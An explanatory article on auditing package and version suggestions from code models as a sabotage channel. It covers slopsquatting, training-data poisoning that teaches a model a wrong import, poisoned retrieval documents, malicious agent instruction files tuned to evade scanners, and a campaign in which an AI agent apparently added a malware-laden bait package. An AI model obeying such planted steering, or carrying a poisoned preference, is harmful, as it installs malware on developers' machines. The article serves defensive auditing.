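# Auditing the packages and versions that code models suggest, as a possible channel for sabotage

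## How a model's suggestion becomes installed software

Code models are language models that write programs on request. Programmers use them in chat windows, inside editors, and as agents that run commands themselves. The lines that a model writes are usually a small part of the code that runs. For example, a short script that reads a PDF depends on a large body of code that other people wrote and published as packages, which are units of reusable software that a tool downloads and installs by name. So a model that answers a programming request also chooses which packages to use, in which versions, and from which sources.

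A model's choice of packages and versions is a possible channel for sabotage. A reviewer can read every line the model wrote, find nothing wrong, and still end up with malicious software on the machine, because the harmful code is in a package that those lines only name.

### From a request to a list of packages

Suppose a developer asks for a Python script that reads a table from a PDF. A reasonable answer uses Camelot, a real library for this job, and has two parts. One is a command for the terminal:

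```
pip install camelot-py
```

The other is the program:

```
import camelot
tables = camelot.read_pdf("report.pdf")
```

pip is Python's usual package manager, the tool that fetches and installs packages. The command makes it look up camelot-py in a registry, the public service from which packages come. Python's registry is PyPI. JavaScript's is npm, which is confusingly also the name of the JavaScript package manager. The import line does its work later, when the script runs and loads the installed code.

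The install command and the import line use different names, and both are correct. The PDF library's instructions on PyPI's *Camelot* page are to install camelot-py and import camelot. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that matching names are only a convention, which PyPI does not enforce. The image library Pillow, for instance, provides a module named PIL. The guide warns against seeing `import foo` and blindly installing foo, since that may fetch an unintended or even malicious package. The PyPI package actually named Camelot is unrelated to PDFs. Its own *Camelot* page on PyPI describes a framework for building desktop business applications, with a release built for Python 2.7. A developer who guesses the install name from the import line therefore requests the wrong software, which is harmless in this case only because of who happens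 to hold the name.

In a lasting project the developer also writes the package into a manifest, a file that lists the project's dependencies (the packages it needs). Python projects often use requirements.txt for this and JavaScript projects use package.json. A model may well write this file too, and it may add a version:

```
camelot-py==1.0.9
```

The requirement `camelot-py==1.0.9` is a version pin. pip's *Repeatable Installs* defines pinning as using the `==` operator to require one specific version. Without a pin, pip installs the latest version that satisfies the project's constraints, according to its reference page for the install command. piwheels' *camelot-py* page dates version 1.0.9 to August 2025 and version 2.0.0 to June 2026, so a project with this pin gets older code than an unpinned one. A model whose training data ends before June 2026 cannot know about 2.0.0 unless it looks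 the package up. This doesn't make 1.0.9 unsafe, and developers have good reasons to pin, mainly to keep bugs and incompatibilities in new releases out of a working project. But a pin also keeps any flaws in the chosen version in the project.

Installing the package the model named also installs the packages it depends on. A build recipe for camelot-py 1.0.9 on Tangled, a code-hosting site, lists eleven direct dependencies, including pandas, pypdf and Pillow. Those packages can have dependencies of their own, which are transitive dependencies of the project. The *Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers* from ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports that express, a popular JavaScript web framework, has about 27 direct dependencies, and that installing it with npm puts 68 packages on disk. If a model suggests only express, an audit limited to the names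 in its answer covers one of those 68 packages.

The package manager can record the exact version of every package, including transitive ones, in a lockfile. npm writes package-lock.json. Python has had a standard format since April 2025, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* shows what an entry can hold: the package's name and version, the web address of the file, and a hash, which is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor should distinguish the manifest from the lockfile, because the manifest lists what a person or model requested, while the lockfile records what the package manager selected to meet that request. Recording a package in a lockfile does not check its quality, so if the requested package is malicious, every machine that installs from the lockfile will get the same malicious package.

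### Why installing a package can run its code

For many packages, installation runs code as well as copying files, so the danger can start before anyone runs the program. *The stages of package installation* (2026) divides the work into six steps: fetching metadata about what exists, resolving (choosing one consistent set of versions), downloading, unpacking, building, and post-install. In this model, only the last two run code from the package. Building compiles packages that come as source code, using instructions the package supplies. Post-install hooks are small programs that a package may run to finish its setup. Nearly all the known cases of a package stealing credentials during installation happened in these two steps.

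In practice, pip may run a package's code while it is still deciding which versions to install. For most of pip's history, the only reliable way to learn what a source package depended on was to run its setup.py, an ordinary Python program that can contain any code. The resolver could therefore execute code from versions that it later rejected. Python has since moved towards metadata that pip can read without running anything, but packages available only as source can still trigger the old behaviour. Anyone auditing a suspect package by asking pip to work out its dependencies may therefore be running that package's code, and should do so in a sandbox.

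pip's *Secure installs* is frank about the default, which "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The option `--only-binary :all:` changes this by refusing source packages. What remains are pre-built packages (Python's are called wheels), which run nothing at install time, as Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies*, point out. They add that package managers prefer the pre-built form when there is one. Camelot's version 2.0.0 comes in both forms, so the developer in the example would normally get the wheel.

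Older descriptions of JavaScript installs are now misleading. When Ladisa and colleagues wrote, npm ran a package's install hooks automatically. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs them only if the developer allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses by default to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that npm now also blocks packages that have no install script but contain a file that would make npm compile native code. Permissions are stored in the `allowScripts` field of package.json, and the installer skips the scripts of any dependency without a matching entry there, according to npm's documentation. This is an improvement, but code models edit package.json, so a new entry in `allowScripts` deserves the same scrutiny as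 a new package.

Blocking a package's code from running at install time often only delays it. Ladisa and colleagues studied seven language ecosystems and found three techniques for running malicious code during installation and four for running it afterwards. In Python, code in a package's `__init__.py` file runs as soon as a program imports the package, so the import line in the PDF script would be enough to run it. For Go and Java, they found no install-time techniques, but the run-time ones were still available.

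ENISA distinguishes installed code from reachable code, the part an application can execute, and notes that a flaw in a function the application never calls is less likely to be exploitable. The same reasoning does not apply to malware, because its author chooses where to put it and will choose a place that runs.

### Three attacks on package names

According to Ladisa and colleagues, an attacker needs a malicious package that people can download, someone who installs it, and a way to make its code run. The code can run when the package is installed or imported. Publishing the package is also easy. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of the package names that current models invent, reports that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The hard part is getting a developer to request the package,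 and three well-known attacks differ mainly in how they do this.

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a package name one or two edits away from a popular one and waits for people to mistype the popular name.

Dependency confusion exploits the names of private packages. Many companies keep internal packages on their own registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, a package manager that searches both may install the attacker's package instead. Security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in 2021, and pip's documentation now includes a warning that adding an extra registry to the search exposes private packages to this attack.

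Slopsquatting exploits the fact that language models sometimes suggest a hallucinated package name, meaning one for which the registry holds no package at the time of the suggestion. Churilov describes the steps of the attack. An attacker questions models, collects the invented names and registers malicious packages under them. Later a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker never needs any contact with the developer or with the company behind the model. The definition specifies the time of the suggestion because once the attacker has registered the name, a simple check that the package exists will pass.

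The usual defence against bad dependencies is software composition analysis (SCA). CyberDefenders' *Software Composition Analysis (SCA)* describes it as an automated method that identifies the third-party components in an application and assesses the risk of each. According to the security company Rapid7, the tool builds an inventory of components, including transitive dependencies, and compares it with outside data such as vulnerability databases. Tools may also flag outdated packages and awkward licences. SCA is good at recognising problems that somebody has already reported, but it is much less useful against a package that an attacker uploaded yesterday, and it does not examine why a model suggested a package.

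### What an auditor looks for

Four kinds of suggestion need checking, and they call for different checks.

1. A name that does not exist. Today the installation simply fails, which is the harmless outcome. The risk is that somebody registers the name before the next developer tries it.
2. An old version with known flaws. Public records identify such flaws by CVE numbers, so this is the kind that SCA handles best. Age alone is a poor guide, in both directions. ENISA's example is node-serialize, a JavaScript package whose latest release is eleven years old and has a known critical vulnerability. The recommended remedy is not to use the package, yet people still download it every week. A rule such as "always take the newest version" would let it through.
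3. A real package that an attacker controls. The attacker may have written it from scratch or taken over a legitimate one. It exists, it installs without complaint, and it may even do the job it advertises. Until somebody reports it, the only visible sign in the model's answers may be that the model recommends it more often than its merits explain.
4. A setting that changes where software comes from. The package name can be perfectly ordinary while a line elsewhere adds another registry, or replaces the name with a Git repository or a web address. pip accepts all of these. A reviewer who checks names and versions alone will miss it.

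One answer can combine several of these, for instance an outdated version from an unfamiliar registry.

### Three causes of the same suggestion

When a model suggests a manifest that pins a package to a version with a serious known flaw, the suggestion alone does not show why the model chose that version. It may be an error that arose because the training data contained many examples with that version and little or nothing about the fix. An outsider may also have manipulated what the model read while working on the task, such as a web page or a project's documentation that recommends the flawed version. Or somebody may have sabotaged the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so that it prefers that version. Such a preference can be constant, or it can appear only with a trigger, a feature of the prompt or context that activates it. Text that an outsider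 plants in the training data also counts as sabotage of the weights, since its effect stays in the model after the original page is gone.

An error in the model, a sabotaged preference and a manipulated document all produce the same text on the screen. The document stops affecting suggestions once the model no longer reads it, but an error or a sabotaged preference persists from one task to the next, and those two are much harder to tell apart.

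In slopsquatting, a model invents a package name unaided and an attacker exploits the mistake by publishing malware under that name. Because it has a real attacker and a real victim, it is easy to mistake for sabotage of the model. Churilov's threat model assumes that nobody has compromised the model's provider and that the adversary has done no fine-tuning (further training of the model). An auditor who finds malware behind a suggested name has therefore found an attack, but would need other evidence to show that anyone tampered with the model.

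## How a model can be made to suggest an attacker's package

In slopsquatting, the attacker is limited to the names a model invents. With steering, the attacker chooses the package first and then raises the rate at which a model suggests it, so the package can have any name and may even be a real one with a legitimate history.

An attacker can make a model suggest their package through the model's weights, usually by poisoning its training data, or through its context. The context is everything the model reads while it works on a task, including the user's request, instruction files and package descriptions. Researchers have made both methods work in experiments, with success rates from zero to 100%, and one criminal campaign appears to have used the context against real coding agents.

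### Poisoned training data

Code poisoning goes back to at least 2021. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trace it from an attack that fine-tuned GPT-2 to write vulnerable code through to TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, later attacks that hide the poison better. All of these attacks put the flaw in the code the model writes. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used poisoning to train six biases into models, including a bias in the choice of library.

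The attacker in this scenario needs very little access. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Companies often buy these examples from vendors, who employ large numbers of remote contractors with little supervision. The attacker gets a few contractors to slip in poisoned examples once, controls nothing else, and doesn't know which model the company is training.

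In the library test, the poisoned answers imported BeautifulSoup, a Python tool for extracting data from web pages, from `bs5` instead of the correct `bs4`. The name bs5 stood for a deprecated or unverified library. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, a fairly small Google model, on 5,000 Python exercises and counted how often it then imported bs5. With clean training data it never did. With the poison it did so in 58.0% of its answers. (Chaudhari and colleagues also give a success rate of "up to 75.8%" for their two code tests together. That figure comes from the other test, where the poison made password generators predictable, so 58.0% is the one to cite for libraries.)

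The paper's standard budget for an attack on a single task is 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of a training set of 10,000. The code tests used a training set of 5,000, so the same 25 examples would make up 0.5% of it. One contractor could plausibly write that many examples.

The poisoning also spread to a second model through distillation, a common way of making a smaller, cheaper model. A developer sends requests to a large "teacher" model and trains a "student" on its answers. Chaudhari and colleagues distilled the poisoned Gemma model into Qwen2-7B, which comes from a different company. The student imported bs5 in 77.0% of its answers, more often than its teacher did. They describe this amplification as surprising, but it appeared in every pair of models they tried. An organisation that distils a model from someone else's can therefore inherit a steered import without handling the poisoned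 examples. It does handle the teacher's answers, though, and in this case checking their imports would have found bs5 immediately.

Most of the paper's evidence about stealth comes from a different bias, in which the model inserted advertisements for a fictional company into summaries of product reviews. The poisoned teacher did this in 69.4% of the summaries and in none of its answers to other tasks, including closely related ones such as summaries of film reviews. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. One common filter on training data discards text with high perplexity, which is roughly how surprising the text is to a language model. It would have kept the poisoned examples, whose perplexity averaged 7.8 against 14.1 for the clean ones. A second filter, a language model that rated examples for bias, couldn't tell the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

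Not all of this applies to libraries, because a reviewer can check an import against a list, whereas identifying an advertisement worked into a summary takes judgement. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend flagging any training example whose code uses a library outside an approved list. That would stop bs5, but not an attacker who steers the model towards a package already on the list, a case they did not test.

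The experiment is also small. Chaudhari and colleagues present it as a scaled-down version of how companies tune their models, and 25 examples might not have the same effect in a much larger training set. It does show that poisoned examples can teach a model a wrong import, though the researchers did not report whether the model's other imports stayed normal. If the 58% rate holds for web-scraping requests in general, an auditor who made five such requests would have about a 99% chance of seeing the bias, but one who never asked for a web scraper might miss it.

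### Poisoned documentation

Many coding tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the prompt. This helps models use libraries correctly, but it also lets whoever writes the documents influence the answer. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) measured this influence in *ImportSnare*, using models that had not been tampered with. Their attacker could add documents to the collection but could not edit or delete existing ones, and did not know what users would ask.

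The tests covered 21 package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript. Some were the names of real malicious packages from the past, and others were invented, typically by adding a reassuring word to a popular library's name. An attack counted as successful only if the name appeared in an import statement, not just in a comment.

Ye and colleagues summarise their results as success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which both draw charts in Python. The study covers 72 combinations of a Python package name with one of six leading models of the time, but only three of them exceed 50%. Two of the three involve a fake seaborn whose name contained the word "malware". The third involves a fake matplotlib, which got into 67.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers but only 9.7% of GPT-4o's and 3.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

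Those two seaborn results also come from very few answers. All the percentages for seaborn are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test questions. A success rate of 53.3% would then be eight of the 15 answers.

The programming language made a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every Rust name succeeded at least half the time, and one reached 95.9%. No JavaScript name got above 16.3% on any of the six models. Misspellings of popular names mostly did badly, because models tend to correct them. A misspelling of `requests`, the standard Python library for fetching web pages, succeeded on only one of the six models, 12.5% of the time. Names that sounded like a safer or newer edition of a library did better. So an auditor who searches only for misspellings of popular names, as one would for typosquatting, is likely to miss the more effective fakes.

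In a test with the fake matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers gradually increased the number of poisoned documents. Success began to rise once these exceeded 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. The study's headline success rates needed a higher share of poisoned documents. They made up 0.15% of the collection in the main matplotlib test and 2.81% for one JavaScript library.

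Ye and colleagues argue that what matters is how many poisoned documents the search puts in the model's prompt, so the ratio is probably the wrong thing to worry about. In the main matplotlib test, an average of more than seven of the ten documents in the prompt were poisoned, so most of what the model read favoured the fake package. Getting that many into the prompt depends on the search software. The researchers tuned their documents against one search model, and the attack often weakened or failed when they switched to others. For a fake version of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one alternative and to zero with two more. An attacker who doesn't know which search software a company uses should expect results closer to these lower figures.

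The answers showed few other signs of trouble. Ye and colleagues ran three standard code checkers on programs written with poisoned and with clean documentation, and found no statistically significant difference in security flaws, code quality or style errors. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to look for suspicious libraries. It caught some attacks, and did better with the whole prompt than with only the finished answer. The model that wrote the code sometimes gave the attack away by adding a comment to explain its choice, such as a remark that the library was safer, so comments that justify a dependency are worth checking.

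The attack also worked on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used coding tools, but only in demonstrations, with no success rates reported.

### Malicious instruction files

Coding agents also read instruction files that specify, for example, a project's coding style, its preferred frameworks and how to run its tests. Some products call these files skills or rules. Developers often copy them from public marketplaces or other people's repositories. The agent loads an instruction file as trusted guidance for task after task, whereas a document in a RAG collection affects an answer only when a search retrieves it.

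Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, call the resulting attack Dependency Steering. They added text favouring a package of their choice to a harmless instruction file, and gave five openly available models ordinary Python tasks. They then counted how often the answers included the package in imports, install commands or manifest entries. In the main tests, the target was a made-up package name resembling `requests`. The table gives results for tasks about well-known packages that were written by a language model. The "plain instruction" simply recommends the target by name, while the "optimised file" uses wording from an automated search for more effective text.

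| Model | Answers with an invented package, harmless file | Answers with the target, plain instruction | Answers with the target, optimised file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 7.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.8% | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.6% | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0% | 61.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |

The models that invented the fewest packages on their own were the easiest to steer, so a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is hard to steer. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made up no package names when given the harmless file, but it suggested the attacker's package in every answer when given the malicious one. A plausible reason is that better coding models are also better at following the instructions they find in a project.

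The rates were lower on tasks taken from the most popular programming questions on Stack Overflow, where the optimised files succeeded between 21.4% and 62.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues obtained their main results with the stealth requirements switched off, to find the upper limit. A file that also has to look innocent to a careful reader may do worse. They tested no commercial agents, so the study gives no rate for the products that most developers use.

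An attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim runs. When the researchers built a file against one Qwen model and tried it on another, the success rate often exceeded 80% and sometimes reached 100%. Files worked less well on Phi-4-mini, but so did those built specifically for it. The files also worked on tasks that weren't used to build them and on packages with quite different purposes. They overcame the typo correction that had protected models in the documentation attacks. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never used a misspelled version of requests under the plain instruction, but it did so 74.2% of the time with an optimised file.

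The researchers tried six levels of explicitness in naming the package. Simple disguises of the name made little difference, but the attack's success rate fell to zero when they removed the name or obscured it heavily. To steer a model towards an arbitrary package, the instruction file has to let the model recover the name. A reviewer can therefore list every package that the file recommends and ask why it is there. A plain text search might miss a disguised name, so a person or another model has to read the file.

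Automated scanners were not much help. Liu and colleagues ran the malicious files through eight scanner configurations, with the same outcome for all five models' files:

- None of the three static tools, which inspect the text without running anything, identified the files as malicious. Cisco Skill Scanner and SkillRisk found nothing, and Repello AI's SkillCheck rated the files as low risk.
- Of the four tools that use language models or other machine learning, only Snyk Agent Red Teaming detected the files. Cisco's scanner with its language-model option, Mondoo's SkillCheck and SkillProbe all missed them.
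- SandyClaw, which runs the file in a sandbox and watches what happens, detected them.

The researchers then weakened both detections by feeding the scanners' stated reasons back into the search for better wording, this time only for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With the new wording, Snyk's tool reported no issue, and SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The attack's success rate fell from 89.7% to 65.5%, which is still high. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an instruction file is safe, particularly if the attacker could have used the same scanner.

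### PromptMink: bait packages for coding agents

All of this took place in experiments. The best-documented case outside experiments is PromptMink, a campaign of malicious packages on npm that the security company ReversingLabs has followed since September 2025. In the company's report, *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

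The attackers used two layers of packages. "Bait" packages such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk` offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and legitimate, but a few were "payload" packages that stole passwords and keys from the user's machine. Later versions of the payloads also gave the attackers remote access and copied entire projects. When npm removed one payload in October 2025, the attackers published identical code as `@validate-sdk/v2` the same day. They then released a new version of the bait that listed it as a dependency, so the bait kept its name and any reputation it had built up.

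On 28 February 2026, a change to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency-trading agent, added the bait package as a dependency. The project's history lists Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model, as a co-author. Pezo also found a case from January on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work. A bot there had launched a cryptocurrency and explained that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed.

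Pezo thinks the packages were intended to fool models. He points to the large number of packages and to their README files (the descriptions shown to prospective users), which contain boasts about how well each package does its job. An agent looking for a library reads such descriptions. Before publishing a description, an attacker can test it on the same models that the victims use. ReversingLabs calls the technique LLM optimisation abuse, by analogy with writing web pages to rank highly in a search engine.

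The evidence for this is thinner than the report's title suggests. ReversingLabs documents in detail that the packages were malicious and that the change carries Claude's name. Pezo infers that the attackers wrote the descriptions for models, and he words this cautiously in one place. Elsewhere in the report he states flatly that the group has tricked coding agents more successfully than humans, but he offers two cases and no comparison. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the change, but not whether Claude found the package or the human developer asked for it by name. ReversingLabs also promotes its own tools as the remedy. The press coverage by The Hacker News (2026) relies on the company's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

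The two-layer design matters more for an audit than the attackers' intentions. Claude's change added the name of a real package, which would pass a check for hallucinated names. Reading the bait package's own code would reveal nothing wrong. The malicious package was a transitive dependency, which appears in the lockfile but not in the model's suggestion.

Nothing in Pezo's report points to tampering with Claude. None of the works discussed here documents a released model that somebody had trained to steer dependencies, so the evidence for steering through the weights comes entirely from experiments. This is only slightly reassuring, because models have strong preferences among libraries even when nobody has interfered, and a trained preference for a real package could be mistaken for one of these.

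### What a test of the bare model misses

Only the bs5 experiment involved a sabotaged model. In ImportSnare and Dependency Steering, bad inputs misled clean models. PromptMink is the same kind of case if Claude did choose the package.

The easiest audit is to send a model a few thousand programming requests through its API and examine the packages in the answers. This tests only what is in the weights, so it misses attacks that rely on a poisoned manual, a malicious instruction file or a persuasive README. An auditor who tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B this way could truthfully report that it never suggested the attacker's package, but a developer who used the same model with the malicious instruction file could get that package in 62% to 100% of the answers, depending on the kind of task.

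To find steering through the context, the auditor has to test the whole system as people use it, including its instruction files, document collection and search tools. Saving the exact text in the model's context for each answer also helps, because web pages and package descriptions change, and a suspicious suggestion may be impossible to reproduce a week later.

If a suspicious package turns up, the next step is to repeat the request without the extra material. If the model still suggests the package, that points to the weights, through either sabotage or an ordinary error. If the package disappears, that suggests the context was responsible but does not prove it, because a sabotaged model may have a trigger that happens to be in the removed file. Trying the same file on an unrelated model can help distinguish malicious instructions from a hidden trigger. Liu and colleagues found that malicious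 instructions usually carry over from one model to another, whereas a hidden trigger should work only on the model trained to respond to it, or on a student distilled from that model.

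## Collecting suggestions and extracting package names

An audit of dependency suggestions starts by collecting many model answers and extracting a list of packages from them. Both steps are easy to get wrong. Churilov published three versions of his study before a recheck showed that about a fifth of the invented package names he had counted should not have been included.

### Choosing the requests

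The prompts in published studies are mostly questions that programmers posted online, tasks that a language model wrote, or real conversations with a chatbot.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) built two sets of prompts that Churilov later reused. For the first, they picked 240 subject tags on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and took each tag's 20 most upvoted questions from 2023 and its 20 most upvoted from all earlier years. This gave 9,600 prompts for Python and another 9,600 for JavaScript. For the second, they took the descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages on each language's package registry and had a language model write a coding task from each one.

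The choice of set alone could make two honest audits of the same model differ by a factor of two in the rate of invented names they report. Across Churilov's five models, invented names made up 2.28% and 3.10% of package mentions in the two Stack Overflow subsets, but 4.79% and 5.44% in the two synthetic ones.

Both sets favour common tasks, because Spracklen and colleagues started from popular questions and popular packages. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead examined 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations that contained code. They found 285 invented Python module names, of which 210 appeared only once. None of the names that appeared in hundreds of snippets were invented. They attribute this to the model making up modules mainly for less common tasks.

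Rare tasks matter even more when the concern is sabotage, because a model may be steered toward certain packages in only one subject, such as web scraping. An auditor should therefore list the kinds of work the developers do, including the unusual ones, and write prompts for each.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PinTrace, a benchmark of 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks covering 267 Python libraries. The sampling gives each library a similar chance of inclusion. The benchmark includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which suits a study of vulnerable versions but means the results don't describe Python packages in general.

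Public prompts may also be in the model's training data. Khanmohammadi and colleagues raise this problem for Stack Overflow questions, and Churilov raises it for the Spracklen prompts, which have been public since January 2025. He expects any such leak to make the models look better than they are, but he didn't test this with new prompts. The ChatGPT conversations are public too, so they have the same problem. In a sabotage audit, whoever tampered with the model could also have trained it to behave well on well-known test sets. At least some of the prompts should be new and unpublished, ideally taken from the organisation's own work.

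An auditor who wants to find as many invented names as possible can generate prompts by fuzzing, in which a program produces many varied inputs in search of failures. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes one such tool, HFuzzer, which triggered more distinct invented names and produced more varied coding tasks than an earlier method. Because these prompts are designed to provoke errors, an auditor can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users will see invented names.

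Prompts from any source should leave out the package names under suspicion. When Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) added made-up package names to their prompts in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, the share of invented packages in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. An auditor who asks whether a particular package would be a good choice is mostly measuring how readily the model agrees.

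### Samples, settings and refusals

Churilov collected one answer per prompt, as did Wang and colleagues. This gives a good average over thousands of prompts, but an auditor learns little from it about any single request. If a model suggests a package in 5% of its answers to a request, a single sample will miss it 19 times out of 20. The auditor would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

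More prompts help find a preference that is limited to one subject, while more samples per prompt help find one that shows up only occasionally. A sensible compromise is to run a wide set of prompts once each, then repeat those that gave odd results, perhaps 50 or 100 times each. This needn't be expensive. Churilov estimates that his roughly 200,000 answers cost about $1,160 in API fees, or less than a cent each.

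Sampling settings also affect which packages a model suggests. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Djire and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1.0 on eight small open models. For Python, greedy decoding cut the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 19.3% and the number of packages mentioned from 79,965 to 47,796.

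These greedy results need some caution. Two of the eight models have exactly the same rates under both settings in all four programming languages, which looks more like a mistake in the table than a coincidence.

Greedy decoding makes an audit easier to reproduce, but it misses suggestions that a model makes only some of the time. It is better to use the settings of the tool that the developers use and to save them with every answer, along with the time and the model identifier that the provider returns. Churilov's study shows why these records are needed. In earlier versions, he attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate partly to extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, but he withdrew this explanation after finding that his code had never switched the mode on. He also requested DeepSeek's model through a general name that nominally pointed to V3.2, but response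 data from the same period carried the identifier of a different model, V4 Flash, so it is uncertain which model produced the DeepSeek results.

Some answers contain nothing to audit because the model declined or returned no usable code. Churilov counts both cases as refusals. By this definition, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.27% of the prompts and GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51%. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have contributed to its high refusal rate.

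Some of these may not be ordinary refusals. Spracklen and colleagues deliberately kept Stack Overflow questions that don't call for code, and asked for code only where necessary. An audit should separately count refusals, answers without code, and answers whose code uses no third-party packages. A high refusal rate also makes the remaining answers harder to interpret, because they may not cover a random sample of the tasks.

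### Bare model or agent

Neither Churilov nor Wang and colleagues tested agents. An agent that can search a registry or run an install command may find that a name doesn't exist and try another, so its finished code will probably contain fewer invented names than the answers of a model without tools.

An agent's failed install attempts matter because someone could have registered the requested package name the day before. The finished project won't show these attempts, so auditors should record every command the agent runs. They should also run the test in a sandbox.

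Giving a model registry data doesn't always help either. Djire and colleagues used retrieval to add registry information about five packages to each prompt. For Python, this lowered the share of invented packages by 10.7 percentage points on average. For JavaScript, it raised the share for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 points. They suspect the npm index or the search settings caused the increase. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool with registry access is safer than the bare model.

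### How the form of the request changes the evidence

An audit can detect a model's preference for a version only if the model writes a version down, and whether it does depends heavily on the form of the request. Wang and colleagues gave ten models the same PinTrace tasks in two ways. In inline mode, they asked for a comment with the version number after each third-party import. In manifest mode, which they call explicit, they asked for the code and a separate requirements.txt file with a version for each dependency. The table shows how often six of the ten models specified a version.

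| Model | Library references with a version, inline comments | Library references with a version, manifest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 6.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 8.48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 15.45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.26% | 51.34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.92% | 7.69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.83% | 59.19% |

The ten models specified versions at rates of 26.83–95.18% with inline comments and 6.45–59.19% with a manifest. Only Qwen3-30B specified them more often in the manifest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the output format affects these rates more than the model's ability does. An auditor who requested manifests from GPT-5.4 would have almost no versions to check, and might wrongly report that the model doesn't suggest some versions more often than others.

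Inline comments supply far more versions, but pip ignores comments, so a developer who copies the code and installs the package by name gets whatever version pip selects. The inline mode therefore helps show which versions a model tends to suggest, while a manifest is closer to what a project would install. An audit can use both if it reports their results separately.

An audit should also keep the versions a model gave separate from any the auditor fills in. Where a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the latest release as of February 2026. This is roughly what pip does, but they seem to have counted some of these assumed versions as the models' own choices. They list Django 6.0.1 among the vulnerable versions that models specify most often, with 400 appearances across all ten models. That release is newer than nearly all of the models' training data, so most of the 400 were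 probably assumed versions.

### From an answer to a list of packages

Suppose a model answers a request for a script that groups the colours in a photograph. It gives an install command:

```
pip install Pillow scikit-learn
```

and a program that begins:

```
import os
from PIL import Image
from sklearn.cluster import KMeans
```

These lines contain five names for two packages. Matching the names to the packages takes several steps, and most of the errors in published rates come from skipping or simplifying one of them.

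Install commands are the natural place to start. Churilov finds them with regular expressions (search patterns for text) and keeps only the first package after `pip install`, so in this example he would find Pillow and miss scikit-learn. His patterns also skip manifests and the commands of other package managers, such as uv, Poetry, yarn and pnpm, so he notes that his rates may be too low. An audit should extract every package in the command and save any options and web addresses.

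A parser is better than a text search for extracting imports. Churilov uses Python's `ast` module, which breaks a program into its grammatical parts, and a similar tool for JavaScript. He reduces each Python import to its top-level name, so `sklearn.cluster` becomes `sklearn`. But `ast` rejects an entire program over a single syntax error, which is a real risk with some prompts. When Wang and colleagues requested inline comments, invalid syntax was the main fault in 337 of MiniMax-M2.5's 1,000 answers and 126 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A text search can be the fallback for programs that `ast` rejects.

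Some imports refer to the project's own files. If an answer also creates a file named config.py, then `import config` probably refers to that file, not a PyPI package. An extractor that processes one code block at a time will wrongly count it as a package.

Manifests need to be read line by line. The version operator is part of the suggestion because `>=`, unlike a pin, also accepts versions newer than the one listed. The source of each name (install command, import or manifest) is also worth recording because a later step depends on it.

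Names then need normalising, so that different spellings of one name count as the same package. PyPI ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and dots alike, so Pillow and pillow are the same. Wang and colleagues list `scikit_learn` among the names they could not find on PyPI, although PyPI treats it as scikit-learn. Many JavaScript package names begin with a scope, such as `@solana-launchpad` in the PromptMink bait package, and the scope has to stay in the name. Normalising should not include correcting apparent misspellings, because that erases the evidence of typosquatting.

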